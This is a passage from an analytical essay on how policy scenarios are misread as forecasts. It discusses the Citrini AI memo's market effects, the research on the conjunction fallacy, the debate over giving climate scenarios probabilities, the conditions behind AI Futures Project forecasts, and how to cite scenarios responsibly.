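| Blue Owl Capital | 3.4% | Existing worries about loans to software companies |

Edwards quoted a Deutsche Bank note on IBM's fall while describing the damage done by the memo, but the COBOL news explains that fall better. Blue Owl, which the memo mentions, had already lost much of its value, and by Monday's close it was down 30% for the year.

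The falls in American Express and DoorDash are better evidence that the memo mattered. Citrini had described how AI assistants would ruin both the card company and the food delivery service, which otherwise have little in common. Neither tariffs nor a COBOL tool would obviously hurt both. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) also reported that the losses were concentrated in the sectors the scenario described. On Tuesday, the Dow recovered a little under half of what it had lost and IBM rose 2.7%, while American Express fell another 0.3%, according to Trading Economics' *US Stocks Decline on Week Start* (2026).

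### Whether investors ignored the disclaimer

The price of a share depends on many possible futures, each weighted by its probability, so it can fall even if nobody expects the worst one to happen. A fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that investors took a scenario for a prediction.

Suppose a card company is worth $100 a share in normal times and would lose 60% of that in Citrini's scenario. If investors give the scenario a 5% chance, the share is worth $97. If they read the memo and raise the chance to 17%, the share is worth $89.80, which is 7.4% less than $97. American Express fell by about that much. In this example, investors still think the scenario has an 83% chance of not happening.

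The same reasoning applies to the whole market. In the memo, the S&P 500 peaks near 8,000 and then falls 38%, which would take it to about 4,960, or 28% below its actual level on the Friday before publication. Even if the memo caused all of Monday's 1% fall, investors needed to raise their estimate of the probability of such a crash by only about four percentage points (1.04 / 28).

A revision of that size fits the aim stated in the preface, where Citrini Research hoped to leave readers better prepared for "left tail risks", meaning unlikely but very bad outcomes. Share prices therefore don't show whether investors heeded the disclaimer. Some may have sold because they believed the story, and others because they expected everyone else to sell.

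Oninvest reports that Van Geelen told Bloomberg he was surprised by the reaction and would not have made the piece free if he had expected it to move share prices. He thought it had alarmed investors who were already anxious about AI. Choe's figures fit that explanation, because software companies such as AppLovin had been losing value for weeks.

### What became of the disclaimer in the press

Some journalists passed on the disclaimer in Citrini's memo. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted it before listing the market falls, and The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) called the memo a thought experiment. Headlines were less careful. For example, International Business Times' *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction* calls the memo "financial fiction" in its text but a prediction in its title.

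The headline of *Citrini research* (2026), from the financial news site Invezz, included the forecast "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028". Another Invezz article, *Citrini's 'thought exercise' on AI sparks selloff in Visa, DoorDash, others*, explained that the firm had explicitly called its piece on AI a scenario. Anyone who saw only the first headline could not have been influenced by that disclaimer.

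Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode with Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*. The broadcast included occasional announcements that it was a dramatisation, and Krugman writes that thousands of Americans panicked anyway. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic. If they are right, the comparison is also a reason to distrust early reports of how badly an audience misunderstood something.

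### Citadel's reply

On 24 February, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by Frank Flight, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It mocks the idea that anyone could infer future job losses "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario. Citrini had not claimed such certainty about its story.

Flight first compared the scenario with current data, as one would test a forecast. Unemployment was 4.28%, job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier, and surveys showed no surge in the share of adults using AI daily for work. These figures are good evidence that AI was not yet destroying jobs on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about 2028. In the memo, postings for software jobs collapse only at the end of 2026, and new unemployment claims surge in the third quarter of 2027. The economy of February 2026 would have looked healthy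 whether or not a crisis was coming, much as emissions up to 2020 could not show which pathway the world would follow to 2100.

The rest of the rebuttal, about the mechanism, is more damaging. Replacing most office workers would take far more computing power than companies now use. As companies competed for chips and electricity, AI would become more expensive, until human workers were cheaper for some tasks. Flight also pointed out that economic output equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. If output rises while consumers spend less, at least one of the others has to rise. This objection applies only partly to the memo's scenario, because AI investment keeps growing there and the economy is in recession by mid-2027.

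Citadel Securities concluded that a lasting collapse in demand would require much faster adoption of AI, almost complete replacement of labour, no fiscal response, very little new investment to absorb the profits, and unlimited growth in computing power. It gave no probability for any of these conditions. The list is still useful, because a reader who is certain Congress would send people money can reject the scenario on that ground alone.

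A scenario has to be internally consistent even if nobody expects it to happen, so a disclaimer is no defence against the criticism that it is inconsistent. The Irish Times reported a similar complaint from the economist Tyler Cowen, who told readers that "very little is based on sound macroeconomics".

### A price on the scenario

Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events, opened a market on whether the "Citrini scenario" would happen before July 2028. To do that, it had to turn 7,000 words of story into conditions that somebody could check. At least three of these five have to occur:

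| Kalshi's condition | In Citrini's memo |
|---|---|
| Unemployment above 10% | 10.2% |
| S&P 500 more than 30% below its level when the market opened | About 28% below |
| Home values down more than 10% in a year in at least one of six cities | Down 11% in San Francisco |
| Labour's share of national income below 50% | 46% |
| Consumer prices lower than a year earlier | Fears of deflation, but no figure |

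The memo would barely qualify, and its stock market crash would narrowly miss the threshold. None of the conditions is about AI. The 2008–2009 financial crisis would have met three of them, because share prices fell by more than half, house prices collapsed in several of the cities, and consumer prices fell for part of 2009.

According to Kalshi, traders first put the chance of the market's conditions being met at about 10%, but in March 2026 they put it at over 30%. That figure is only an upper limit on the chance of the memo's own story, because any future that matches the story would meet the conditions, but so would many others. Kalshi nevertheless summarised the price as a 30% chance of "the 'Citrini scenario' happening". The memo's preface had ruled out prediction, but within about a month of publication its scenario had been given the probability of a much broader event.

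The market price is also a rough estimate. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026), an automated summary, reports a price of 29% in mid-June, when traders held open positions worth only about $192,000. To correct a wrong price, traders would have had to tie up money for two years.

### Detailed stories and imagined events

Experiments give some reason to expect disclaimers to have a limited effect. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman report asking 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference in Istanbul to estimate the probability of events in the following year. One group considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another considered a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension.

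An invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone, because an invasion is only one of the ways a suspension could come about. Yet the average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and the forecasters in Istanbul made it despite their professional training. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to believe. Citrini's memo does the same for 10% unemployment. Adding this kind of detail makes a story more convincing even though it lowers the story's probability.

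Each of those analysts saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. In another of the experiments, 142 students saw both statements together. After reading about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, 85% thought it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. Asking for counts instead of percentages made this kind of answer less common. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had suffered one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25% did.

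John Carroll's *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) describes experiments closer to reading a scenario. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory afterwards thought it more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory. He found a similar effect with a college football team's season. The participants' expectations shifted even though they knew they were only imagining, which was in effect a disclaimer.

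Later researchers found that the effect depends on how easy an event is to picture. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) had students imagine catching an invented disease. Imagining it made the disease seem more likely when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely when they were vague, such as an inflamed liver. The former manager who now drives for Uber in Citrini's memo is easy to picture, like the familiar symptoms.

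### Likelihood words and fiction labels

The IPCC gives fixed meanings to phrases such as "very likely", which means a probability above 90%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers what probabilities they thought sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. Their answers were far from the official meanings, even when they could look those meanings up. The answers were closer when the sentence itself included the numerical range.

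Budescu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2014 with 25 samples from 24 countries, using 17 languages. Readers again took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and putting numbers next to the words again helped. These experiments tested statements that carry a likelihood, so they are indirect evidence about scenarios that don't. But a definition in a separate table is like a disclaimer in a preface, because readers have to remember it and apply it later to a sentence that seems clear without it.

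In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) gave participants a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a child in a shopping centre, telling some that it was journalism and others that it was fiction. Readers who were more absorbed in the story held beliefs that fitted it better, for example about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have, and the label made no reliable difference. This suggests that disclaimers may have little effect on how readers take a scenario, although the study measured beliefs about the present world, and calling a story fiction is different from saying that a scenario is not a prediction.

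None of these experiments gave two groups the same scenario, labelled "not a prediction" for only one of them. A simple test would be to randomly assign readers to Citrini's memo with or without its preface, then ask them all how likely unemployment is to exceed 10% by June 2028. If the standard deviation of their answers is about 25 percentage points, the usual 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect would require around 400 readers in each group (16 × 25² / 5²). Adding a third group that read nothing would show how much the memo itself changed readers' estimates.

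Random assignment would separate the effect of the label from the effects of tariffs, Anthropic's announcements and other news, which nobody can do for 23 February. The market episode has the advantage that its readers chose to read the memo, many of them knew the companies well, and they risked real money on their judgement. They were also reacting to one another, so an investor who fully accepted the disclaimer could still have had a good reason to sell DoorDash on Monday morning if they expected other investors to have seen only the headline.

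## Whether a scenario should carry a probability

Readers in Budescu's research understood likelihood words better when the words came with numbers, which suggests publishing every scenario with a probability. Climate researchers have argued about whether to do so since 2001, when Stephen Schneider debated it in *Nature* with two people who had worked on the IPCC's scenarios.

### Schneider against Grübler and Nakicenovic

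The disputed scenarios came from the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000), which describes all 40 as "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". Schneider wanted experts to assign probabilities. He argued, according to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), that decision-makers who estimate their own probabilities lack the techniques experts have for controlling known biases.

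A user who reads "equally valid" as "equally likely" will get probabilities that depend on how the scenarios are sorted. The 40 scenarios form four families. One family, A1, contains three groups, and the other families have one group each. If the user gives each family the same weight and divides A1's share equally among its groups, the fossil-fuel-intensive group gets a probability of 8% (1/4 × 1/3). If the user weights all six groups equally, the same group gets 17%.

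Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on choices people have yet to make, so probabilities would suggest a precision that nobody has. Nakicenovic developed the argument with the policy analyst Robert Lempert and others in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert et al., 2004). They described climate policy as a case of "deep uncertainty", in which people do not know or cannot agree on how the system works, how probable the inputs are, or which outcomes are better. They feared that decision-makers would believe whichever expert probabilities suited their own values and then treat those numbers as facts about the future.

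Bookmakers quote odds on football matches and elections, so a scenario can depend on human choices and still carry a probability. The lack of a track record is a better reason for doubt. Bookmakers see thousands of results, but nobody has yet been able to check a large set of century-long emission forecasts. Lempert and colleagues also point out that the 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th.

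They were less doubtful about physical quantities. Researchers can estimate climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of CO₂, by comparing models with temperatures measured since 1856. Swart and Petersen likewise concluded that the IPCC's three working groups can legitimately treat uncertainty differently because they study different things with different kinds of information.

The argument was still open when *Global-Change Scenarios* (Parson, Burkett and colleagues, 2007), a review for the US government, listed whether, when and how to assign probabilities as one of the more serious challenges for scenario developers. Its reviewers included both Lempert and Nakicenovic.

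Users still do what Schneider expected. In the newsletter article *The Carbon Dioxide Removal implications of the new CMIP7 future emission scenarios*, Harris calls the Medium scenario "the most likely in the short term", based on an International Energy Agency report. This is a sensible guess, and Harris is right to limit it to the short term.

### Detailed stories and missing alternatives

In 2008, the engineer Granger Morgan and the physicist David Keith, who co-wrote the 2007 review, criticised exploring the future through a few detailed storylines without probabilities. Past projections of energy use had been systematically overconfident, and Morgan and Keith thought storylines would make the overconfidence worse. Detail makes a story seem more probable, as it did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, and makes it harder to think of other ways to reach the same outcome.

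These two effects can push a reader's estimates in opposite directions. Suppose very high emissions could come about in ten separate ways, each with a 1% chance. A reader studies a vivid account of one of them, gives it a 4% chance and forgets the other nine. The reader has overestimated the chance of that one way by a factor of four, but has underestimated the overall chance of very high emissions, putting it at 4% when it is 10%.

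RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, for example, reach the same forcing through nearly opposite societies. Someone who knew only RCP8.5, which assumes a poor, crowded world, could have dismissed that level of forcing once population growth slowed, without considering that a rich world burning a lot of coal could also reach it.

In the lecture slides *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, Morgan also notes that one can attach probabilities to "cones or regions (but not to lines)". A scenario is a single line, so "the High scenario has a 5% chance" has no clear meaning until somebody defines a range, such as annual emissions above 50 billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2100.

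For forecasts of the next few decades, Morgan suggests using the errors in past official energy forecasts to put ranges around new ones. The US Energy Information Administration, for example, repeatedly brought forward the year it expected China to overtake the United States in energy use, and China did so even sooner. For longer periods he recommends simpler models and, for the longest, limits set by basic physical principles.

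### How precise a probability a decision needs

Lempert and colleagues propose starting with a policy and searching for the futures in which it fails. In the usual procedure, which they call "predict-then-act", analysts first estimate how likely various futures are and then look for the policy with the best expected result. Both procedures may run a model thousands of times with randomly chosen inputs. A forecaster reports the spread of the results, while an analyst using Lempert's method sorts the runs by whether the policy worked, then looks for what the failures have in common and for cheap ways to guard against them.

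The analyst considers probabilities last, by asking how likely the bad futures would have to be to justify a different policy. Raising the bridge discussed earlier costs an extra $3 million and might avoid $100 million of damage, so the threshold is 3%. The planner only needs to know whether the chance is above that, so experts who disagree about whether it is 6% or 9% may still agree on what to do.

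This approach still requires judgements about likelihood. An analyst has to decide which futures to include, and those left out don't affect the choice of policy. Lempert and colleagues accept this and even call their method more subjective in many respects, because it makes people state which futures they are prepared to remain vulnerable to.

The dispute returned after Hausfather and Peters published an article in January 2020. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, object to what they describe as a call for a single set of best-estimate probabilities. Flood defences can take decades to plan and last more than 50 years, while sea-level rise is very uncertain after 2050. Lawrence and colleagues recommend plans that can change, with signals to monitor and agreed points at which to act. A city might build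 a moderate sea wall on foundations strong enough for a higher one, and decide in advance what rate of sea-level rise would prompt it to raise the wall.

Yet Lawrence and colleagues agree that the IPCC should indicate that RCP8.5 is "not among the most likely" scenarios, which is already a statement about probability. They object to using one precise set of probabilities for everybody. The sea wall example is a good argument for their objection, because a plan fitted closely to the best estimate may be expensive to correct.

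### Whether "implausible" is a probability

In 2026, ScenarioMIP kept to the tradition of publishing no probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues mention several attempts to calculate them, but say these depend on methods and subjective judgements that researchers do not widely share. They do set out what their own terms mean:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Likely, or probable | Has a relatively high probability, given current trends and common expectations |
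| Plausible | Covers a range of outcomes whose likelihood is not negligible |
| Implausible | Has a likelihood too low to be relevant to ScenarioMIP's purposes |
| Feasible | People could carry it out under realistic assumptions |

Feasibility matters mainly for scenarios with strong climate policy, where the designers have to ask whether countries could cut emissions or remove CO₂ fast enough.

By this definition, calling a scenario "implausible" means judging its probability to be below some threshold, which Van Vuuren and colleagues deliberately do not quantify. They also mention a different test, whether a believable chain of causes leads to the outcome. But the evidence they cite against SSP5-8.5, such as cheaper renewables, suggests that its emissions have become unlikely, not that no chain of causes could produce them.

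This, together with their expectation that people will judge the edges of the new range less likely than the middle, gives a rough ranking by likelihood. The interior scenarios come first, followed by High and Very Low, and then the old high emissions. Nobody can calculate the chance of 4°C from a ranking, but it is much more informative than the 2000 description of scenarios as "equally valid", and it provides part of what Schneider wanted.

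The threshold depends on the purpose. Sarofim and colleagues suggested 1% for general climate analysis, while the designer of a nuclear power station may have to consider events with a 1-in-10,000 chance. A scenario can therefore be implausible for ScenarioMIP but still matter to an engineer.

The designers' assumption that climate change does no damage makes their judgement harder to use. Damage might reduce emissions by slowing the economy, or raise them by making countries less willing to cooperate. The rule for combining scenarios with their probabilities does not help, because it would multiply the designers' judgement by the chance of a world without damage, which is practically zero.

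Van Vuuren doesn't seem to consider the question of likelihood meaningless. He co-authored *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019), which reports experts' judgements of how likely different scenarios are. An organiser still has a reason to be more cautious than a researcher. If ScenarioMIP published "5%" next to High, thousands of users would copy the figure, and many would leave out the assumptions behind it. But if ScenarioMIP publishes no figure, many users will supply their own.

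### Calculating a range of emissions

One of the attempts that Van Vuuren and colleagues mention is by Kevin Rennert and colleagues (2022), who produced the 10,000 emission scenarios that Sarofim and colleagues ran through a climate model. A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers for the year 2100, shows how the method works:

1. Give each input a range of values. Here the medians are a population of 10 billion, an income of $40,000 per person and 75 grams of CO₂ per dollar. All three follow lognormal distributions, with sigmas of 0.15, 0.4 and 0.6.
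2. Draw one value for each input at random and multiply the three. The medians give 30 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and sort the results. The middle 90% is the forecast range, and the share of results above any given level is the chance of exceeding it.
4. Run each result through a simple climate model with many different settings to get a range of warming.

The result depends on whether the inputs are correlated. Rich countries may be able to afford cleaner technology, in which case high incomes would tend to go with low emissions per dollar. The table shows the result for independent inputs and for a correlation of −0.5 between income and emissions per dollar. The last column uses the emissions of SSP5-8.5 in 2100.

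| Assumption | 90% range, billion tonnes of CO₂ a year | Chance of exceeding 126 billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 9 to 101 | 2.6% |
| Income and CO₂ per dollar negatively correlated | 12 to 74 | 0.5% |

The median is 30 billion tonnes in both cases, but the chance of extreme emissions differs by a factor of more than five. There is little data to show how strong the correlation will be in 2100, so Grübler and Nakicenovic's worry about false precision applies most strongly to the extremes, which were the subject of the argument over RCP8.5.

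Policy enters the simulation through the amount of CO₂ emitted per dollar. Rennert and colleagues asked their experts to account for how they expected climate policy to develop, so the results are forecasts. If the experts had assumed that policies stay as they are, the same simulation would have produced projections, with equally precise percentages. A forecaster who extends past trends also assumes that governments will keep changing policy at about the rate they have until now.

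Researchers can then use such simulations to judge existing pathways. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* describes a method that compares simulated emissions with the emissions that would produce each pathway's CO₂ concentrations. Results from five sets of simulations, run with four energy-economy models, suggest that SSP5-8.5 is unlikely in the second half of the century. The method estimates how likely the pathways are relative to one another, so no single pathway needs its own probability.

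### A forecast on one condition

The AI Futures Project already does most of what Schneider asked for. Its forecasters publish whole probability distributions and explain where they depart from their model. In August 2026, for example, Brendan Halstead got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model, and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

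Newspapers still misread the group's forecasts, because a headline has room for only one date. But the group could show which numbers the newspapers had confused because it had published them, whereas RCP8.5's developers had no such numbers to cite.

In the same August update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not been clear what it was forecasting. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government restrictions, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. The group said that all its forecasts would now describe what happens if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". It considers this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

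The condition works much like a no-policy baseline in climate research. The group had just recommended in *AI 2040* that governments delay superintelligence, and judging what a delay would achieve requires an estimate of what would happen without one. The condition is stricter than "no new laws" because it also excludes a company choosing to slow down on its own.

A median that assumes nobody slows development is therefore not an expected date. The invented forecast below gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 under that assumption. The last column adds a 40% chance of a slowdown that delays AGI by three years, whatever the state of the technology.

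| By the end of | Chance of AGI if nobody slows development | Chance of AGI with possible slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 18% |
| 2028 | 50% | 30% |
| 2029 | 62% | 37% |
| 2030 | 70% | 54% |
| 2031 | 76% | 66% |

The figure for 2030, for instance, is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%. The median moves from the end of 2028 to the autumn of 2030, although the forecaster's view of the technology is the same in both columns. A newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI by the end of 2028" would put the median almost two years too early, since the chance of AGI by then is 30%.

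The condition also makes it harder to compare the group's forecasts with its older ones. If a forecaster used to allow for slowdowns and then stopped, the median would move earlier even without any news about AI. In November 2026, the group gave roughly even odds of AGI before 2028 under the same condition, so anyone who wants an overall forecast has to add their own estimate of how likely a slowdown is.

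### When a forecast changes the outcome

Forecasts can also affect the events they are about. A warning of severe warming may persuade governments to pass laws that prevent it, and a forecast of superhuman AI may persuade them to slow its development or race to build it. In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, Dessai and Hulme (2004) call behaviour that responds to information like this "reflexive" and consider it largely intractable for prediction.

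In simple cases, a forecaster can allow for the response. Suppose that AGI would have a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody published a forecast, and that every ten percentage points in a published forecast lead governments to take measures that lower the chance by five. Publishing 60% would reduce the chance to 30% and make the forecast wrong. The forecaster needs a number p that is still right after people have reacted to it:

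p = 60% − 0.5 × p, so p = 40%

Sometimes no published probability can be correct, because governments respond to it. If a scenario has a 60% chance of happening when governments do nothing, and they act only when a forecast exceeds 50%, cutting the chance to 10%, then every forecast is wrong. Any forecast up to 50% is too low because the chance stays at 60%, and any higher forecast is too high because the chance falls to 10%.

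A race can create the opposite problem. Suppose companies invest cautiously if the forecast probability of AGI is 50% or lower, and rush if it is higher. Suppose also that AGI has a 20% chance if they are cautious and a 70% chance if they rush. A forecast of either 20% or 70% would then be correct, and the forecaster's choice between them would help determine how likely AGI is.

Real forecasts rarely have this much influence. Vance read AI 2027, but there is no good evidence that it changed any policy. One group's estimate of emissions in 2100 will hardly affect how much is emitted. The problem is probably greater for AI than for climate, because a few companies and governments could change the pace of AI development within months.

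Conditional forecasts largely avoid the problem of a forecast changing the outcome it predicts. "If nobody slows development, AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028" can remain true even if it persuades a government to step in. Dessai and Hulme saw considerable scope for methods that combine conditional probabilities with scenarios. But if a government does step in, nobody can check the 60%. If development slows only a little, for example because a company holds back a model for three months of safety tests, the forecaster and critics will probably disagree about whether the condition still holds, unless the forecaster said beforehand what would count as a slowdown.

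## How to label and cite a scenario in policy debate

People who cite a scenario often leave out its condition but nearly always repeat its name, so a good name includes the condition. If RCP8.5 had been known as "high emissions without climate policy" rather than "business as usual", anyone claiming that the world was heading for it would have had to explain why governments would adopt no climate policy. The word "high" would also have implied that other no-policy futures had lower emissions.

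Van Vuuren and colleagues named the CMIP7 scenarios after their emissions rather than temperature because climate models will produce a range of temperatures for each scenario.

Names like "High" mean different things in different scenario sets. The 2023 US climate assessment, for instance, calls SSP3-7.0 "High", although SSP3-7.0 leads to more warming than the new High scenario. A writer should therefore add the name of the set, as in "the CMIP7 High scenario".

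The year of an event is a poor name for an AI scenario, as coverage of AI 2027 showed. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, describes five futures with names such as "Slow Burn", "Augmented Growth" and "Take-Off". Its title also contains a year, but readers are unlikely to mistake it for the date when something arrives, because all five futures are set in 2030.

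### Current policy and degrees of warming

Citing a current-policy scenario beside a high one shows how far the high scenario is from the path the world is on, which a better name alone can't do. In Hausfather's figures, for example, the CMIP7 High scenario and Medium, the current-policy one, differ by only 0.4°C in 2100, and their ranges overlap by much more than that. Readers can then see that the climate's response to emissions matters more for 2100 than the choice between these two scenarios. Such a comparison would have made it hard to present RCP8.5 as the result of existing policies. But it may also encourage readers to take Medium as a forecast, so the writer has to keep the words "if policies stay as they were in 2025".

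Reporting impacts by degree of warming separates what happens at 3°C from when the world reaches 3°C. Suppose a study runs a model under RCP8.5 and finds that a region's harvests fall by 12% by 2070, when the model has warmed by 3°C. The researchers can report the result in two parts:

1. At 3°C of warming, harvests fall by 12%.
2. Under RCP8.5, the model reaches 3°C in 2070.

Anyone who doubts RCP8.5 can keep the 12% figure and change the date. Under the Medium scenario, Hausfather expects 3°C around 2110, though it could come decades earlier if the climate is more sensitive than expected. If researchers had routinely reported their results this way, retiring RCP8.5 would have changed the dates in many studies but not their main findings. The US government would also have had less reason to propose warnings on findings about 2°C just because they came from a very high pathway.

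The method works best for effects that follow temperature closely, such as heatwaves. Sea level keeps rising for centuries after temperatures stop rising, so "sea level at 3°C" has no single value. Harvests fall in between. Crops also respond to CO₂ itself, so the loss at 3°C depends partly on how much CO₂ it took to reach that temperature. The number of people who go hungry also depends on population and income, so the writer has to state those assumptions along with the temperature.

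### How central banks use scenarios that are "not forecasts"

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors, publishes climate scenarios for testing banks and economies. It names them by condition. NGFS (2025) describes three of the long-term ones:

| Scenario | Condition | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | Governments add no new policies | about 3°C |
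| Fragmented World | Countries with net-zero targets achieve about 80% of them, and the rest keep their current policies | about 2.4°C |
| Net Zero 2050 | Strict policies start at once and bring global CO₂ emissions to net zero by mid-century | 1.5°C, after a slight overshoot |

In December, NGFS (2025) stated that its scenarios "are not forecasts". Most documented uses are consistent with that. NGFS (2024) cites a survey of financial authorities in 36 jurisdictions, which mainly used climate scenarios to assess risks to financial stability and individual firms, build their own skills and discuss weaknesses with the industry. More than half of those using NGFS scenarios had adjusted them. Making a scenario more severe means treating it as a test rather than a forecast. However, these accounts come from the institutions themselves and do not show whether a bank's board expects the Current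 Policies scenario to happen. Many users also had no part in writing the caveats. Two thirds of the 213 responses to a survey by NGFS (2023) came from outside the network.

A Canadian exercise shows how the word "expected" can hide a condition. In 2024, Canada's federal banking supervisor and Quebec's financial regulator ran a standardised climate test using the approach in *A Methodology to Measure Impacts of Scenarios Through Expected Credit Losses* (2026). The method converts a scenario into changes in the probability that borrowers default, and these into expected credit losses. The standard formula is:

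Expected credit loss = amount lent × probability of default × share lost in a default

Suppose a bank has lent $100 million and loses 40% of any loan that defaults. Under a climate scenario, the probability of default rises from 2% to 3%, so the expected loss rises from $0.8 million to $1.2 million. The extra $0.4 million is expected only if the scenario happens. If the bank gives the scenario a 10% chance and expects no change otherwise, its overall expected loss rises by only $0.04 million. A journalist who took the term "expected loss" from the bank's report and wrote that "the bank expects to lose an extra $0.4 million from climate change" would be presenting a projection as a prediction.

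NGFS has also given mixed advice about what its scenarios are for. In 2024, it warned against using them alone to weigh the costs and benefits of climate action or to find an optimal level of warming, because they leave out tipping points and other damage. In the same note, it claimed "clear evidence" that an orderly transition to net zero by 2050 is the optimal pathway for minimising climate risks and losses. It compared losses of up to 14% of economic output by 2050 under Current Policies with up to 7% under Net Zero 2050. Including the missing damage would probably make Current Policies look even worse, so the ranking of these two is fairly reliable. But comparing a handful of scenarios cannot show that one of them is optimal. NGFS's *Guide to climate scenario analysis for central banks and supervisors* (2025) lists cost-benefit analysis as an objective of scenario analysis, and macroeconomic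 forecasting as one of its uses.

A citation also needs the scenario's version. The fifth version of the NGFS long-term scenarios, released in November 2024, took its estimates of economic damage from a paper in *Nature* by Kotz and colleagues. Critics found that removing one country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained inaccuracies, changed the results. They also found that the paper may have understated its uncertainty. NGFS added a notice to its website in August 2025, and *Nature* retracted the paper that December. According to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, the criticism was serious enough that the journal required a retraction instead of a correction.

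The retraction affected the damage estimates but not the scenarios' emissions or most of their results on the costs of changing the energy system. Earlier versions did not use the retracted paper. *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, by the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars, lists the Bank of England and the European Central Bank as users of the second version, Singapore's central bank of the third and the Bank of Japan of the fourth. Someone who cites "the NGFS Current Policies scenario" without a version could mean any version, so a reader would not know whether the retraction matters.

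### Scenarios for AI policy

The way the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, chose its AI scenarios makes them hard to mistake for a best guess but easy to misread in another way. CFG began with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and cut them to nine, such as whether AI agents can speed up all of AI research at least threefold. It treated each factor as either happening or not, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy and grouped the rest into about ten types.

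Because of the relevance test, readers can't infer likelihoods from the remaining scenarios. CFG left out a future in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers. Someone who counted the scenarios could wrongly conclude that freely available models always lead to disaster, because the team chose to study the cases where they do. A citation should also mention that CFG stopped updating the content in April 2025, before much of the progress that later forecasts take into account.

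The British scenarios raise a different problem, because the same document contains both scenarios and predictions. The Government Office for Science did not assess likelihoods and assumed no policy intervention by the UK government, so that officials could test their own policies against each future. Yet one of its key findings is that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". A minister can quote that finding as a forecast by the office, but not the mass displacement of workers in the "Transformation Economy" scenario, which the office only wants officials to prepare for.

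*AI 2040: Plan A* describes a plan that the AI Futures Project recommends to governments. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 if governments follow the plan, and would otherwise have arrived in 2030. A headline such as "AI 2027 team now expects superintelligence in 2040" would misrepresent the proposal as a 13-year postponement of the group's forecast. The group publishes its forecasts separately and has revised them since July 2026, so the 2030 date is not a substitute for them either.

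Early coverage mostly avoided mistaking the plan for a prediction. Axios' *First look* reported it as a proposal to delay superintelligence, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, stressed that it was not a prediction. The AI Futures Project had said so in its announcement, and the word "plan" probably also helped readers avoid the mistake.

Readers should judge a recommendation by whether its goal is desirable, the steps would achieve it and people could carry them out. One reader made a useful criticism under the announcement, objecting that the plan does not consider a US government takeover of the AI companies, which the reader thought politically likely. It is less damaging to point out that the two governments will probably not sign the agreement, because the group calls the plan only "plausible enough to aim for". Kokotajlo told Axios that it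 was worth recommending a good course even to an audience that would probably not listen.

### What a citation should state

A responsible citation states what kind of scenario it is, its condition, its authors' probability if they gave one, its date and any later revisions, and why it suits the purpose. For three of the scenarios in this debate, the answers are:

| | CMIP7 Medium | AI 2027 | AI 2040: Plan A |
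|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Exploratory | Best-guess narrative | Goal-directed |
| Condition | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | Nobody slows AI development before the story splits in October 2027 | The US and China agree to delay superintelligence |
| Authors' probability | None | None for the story; 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for AGI | None |
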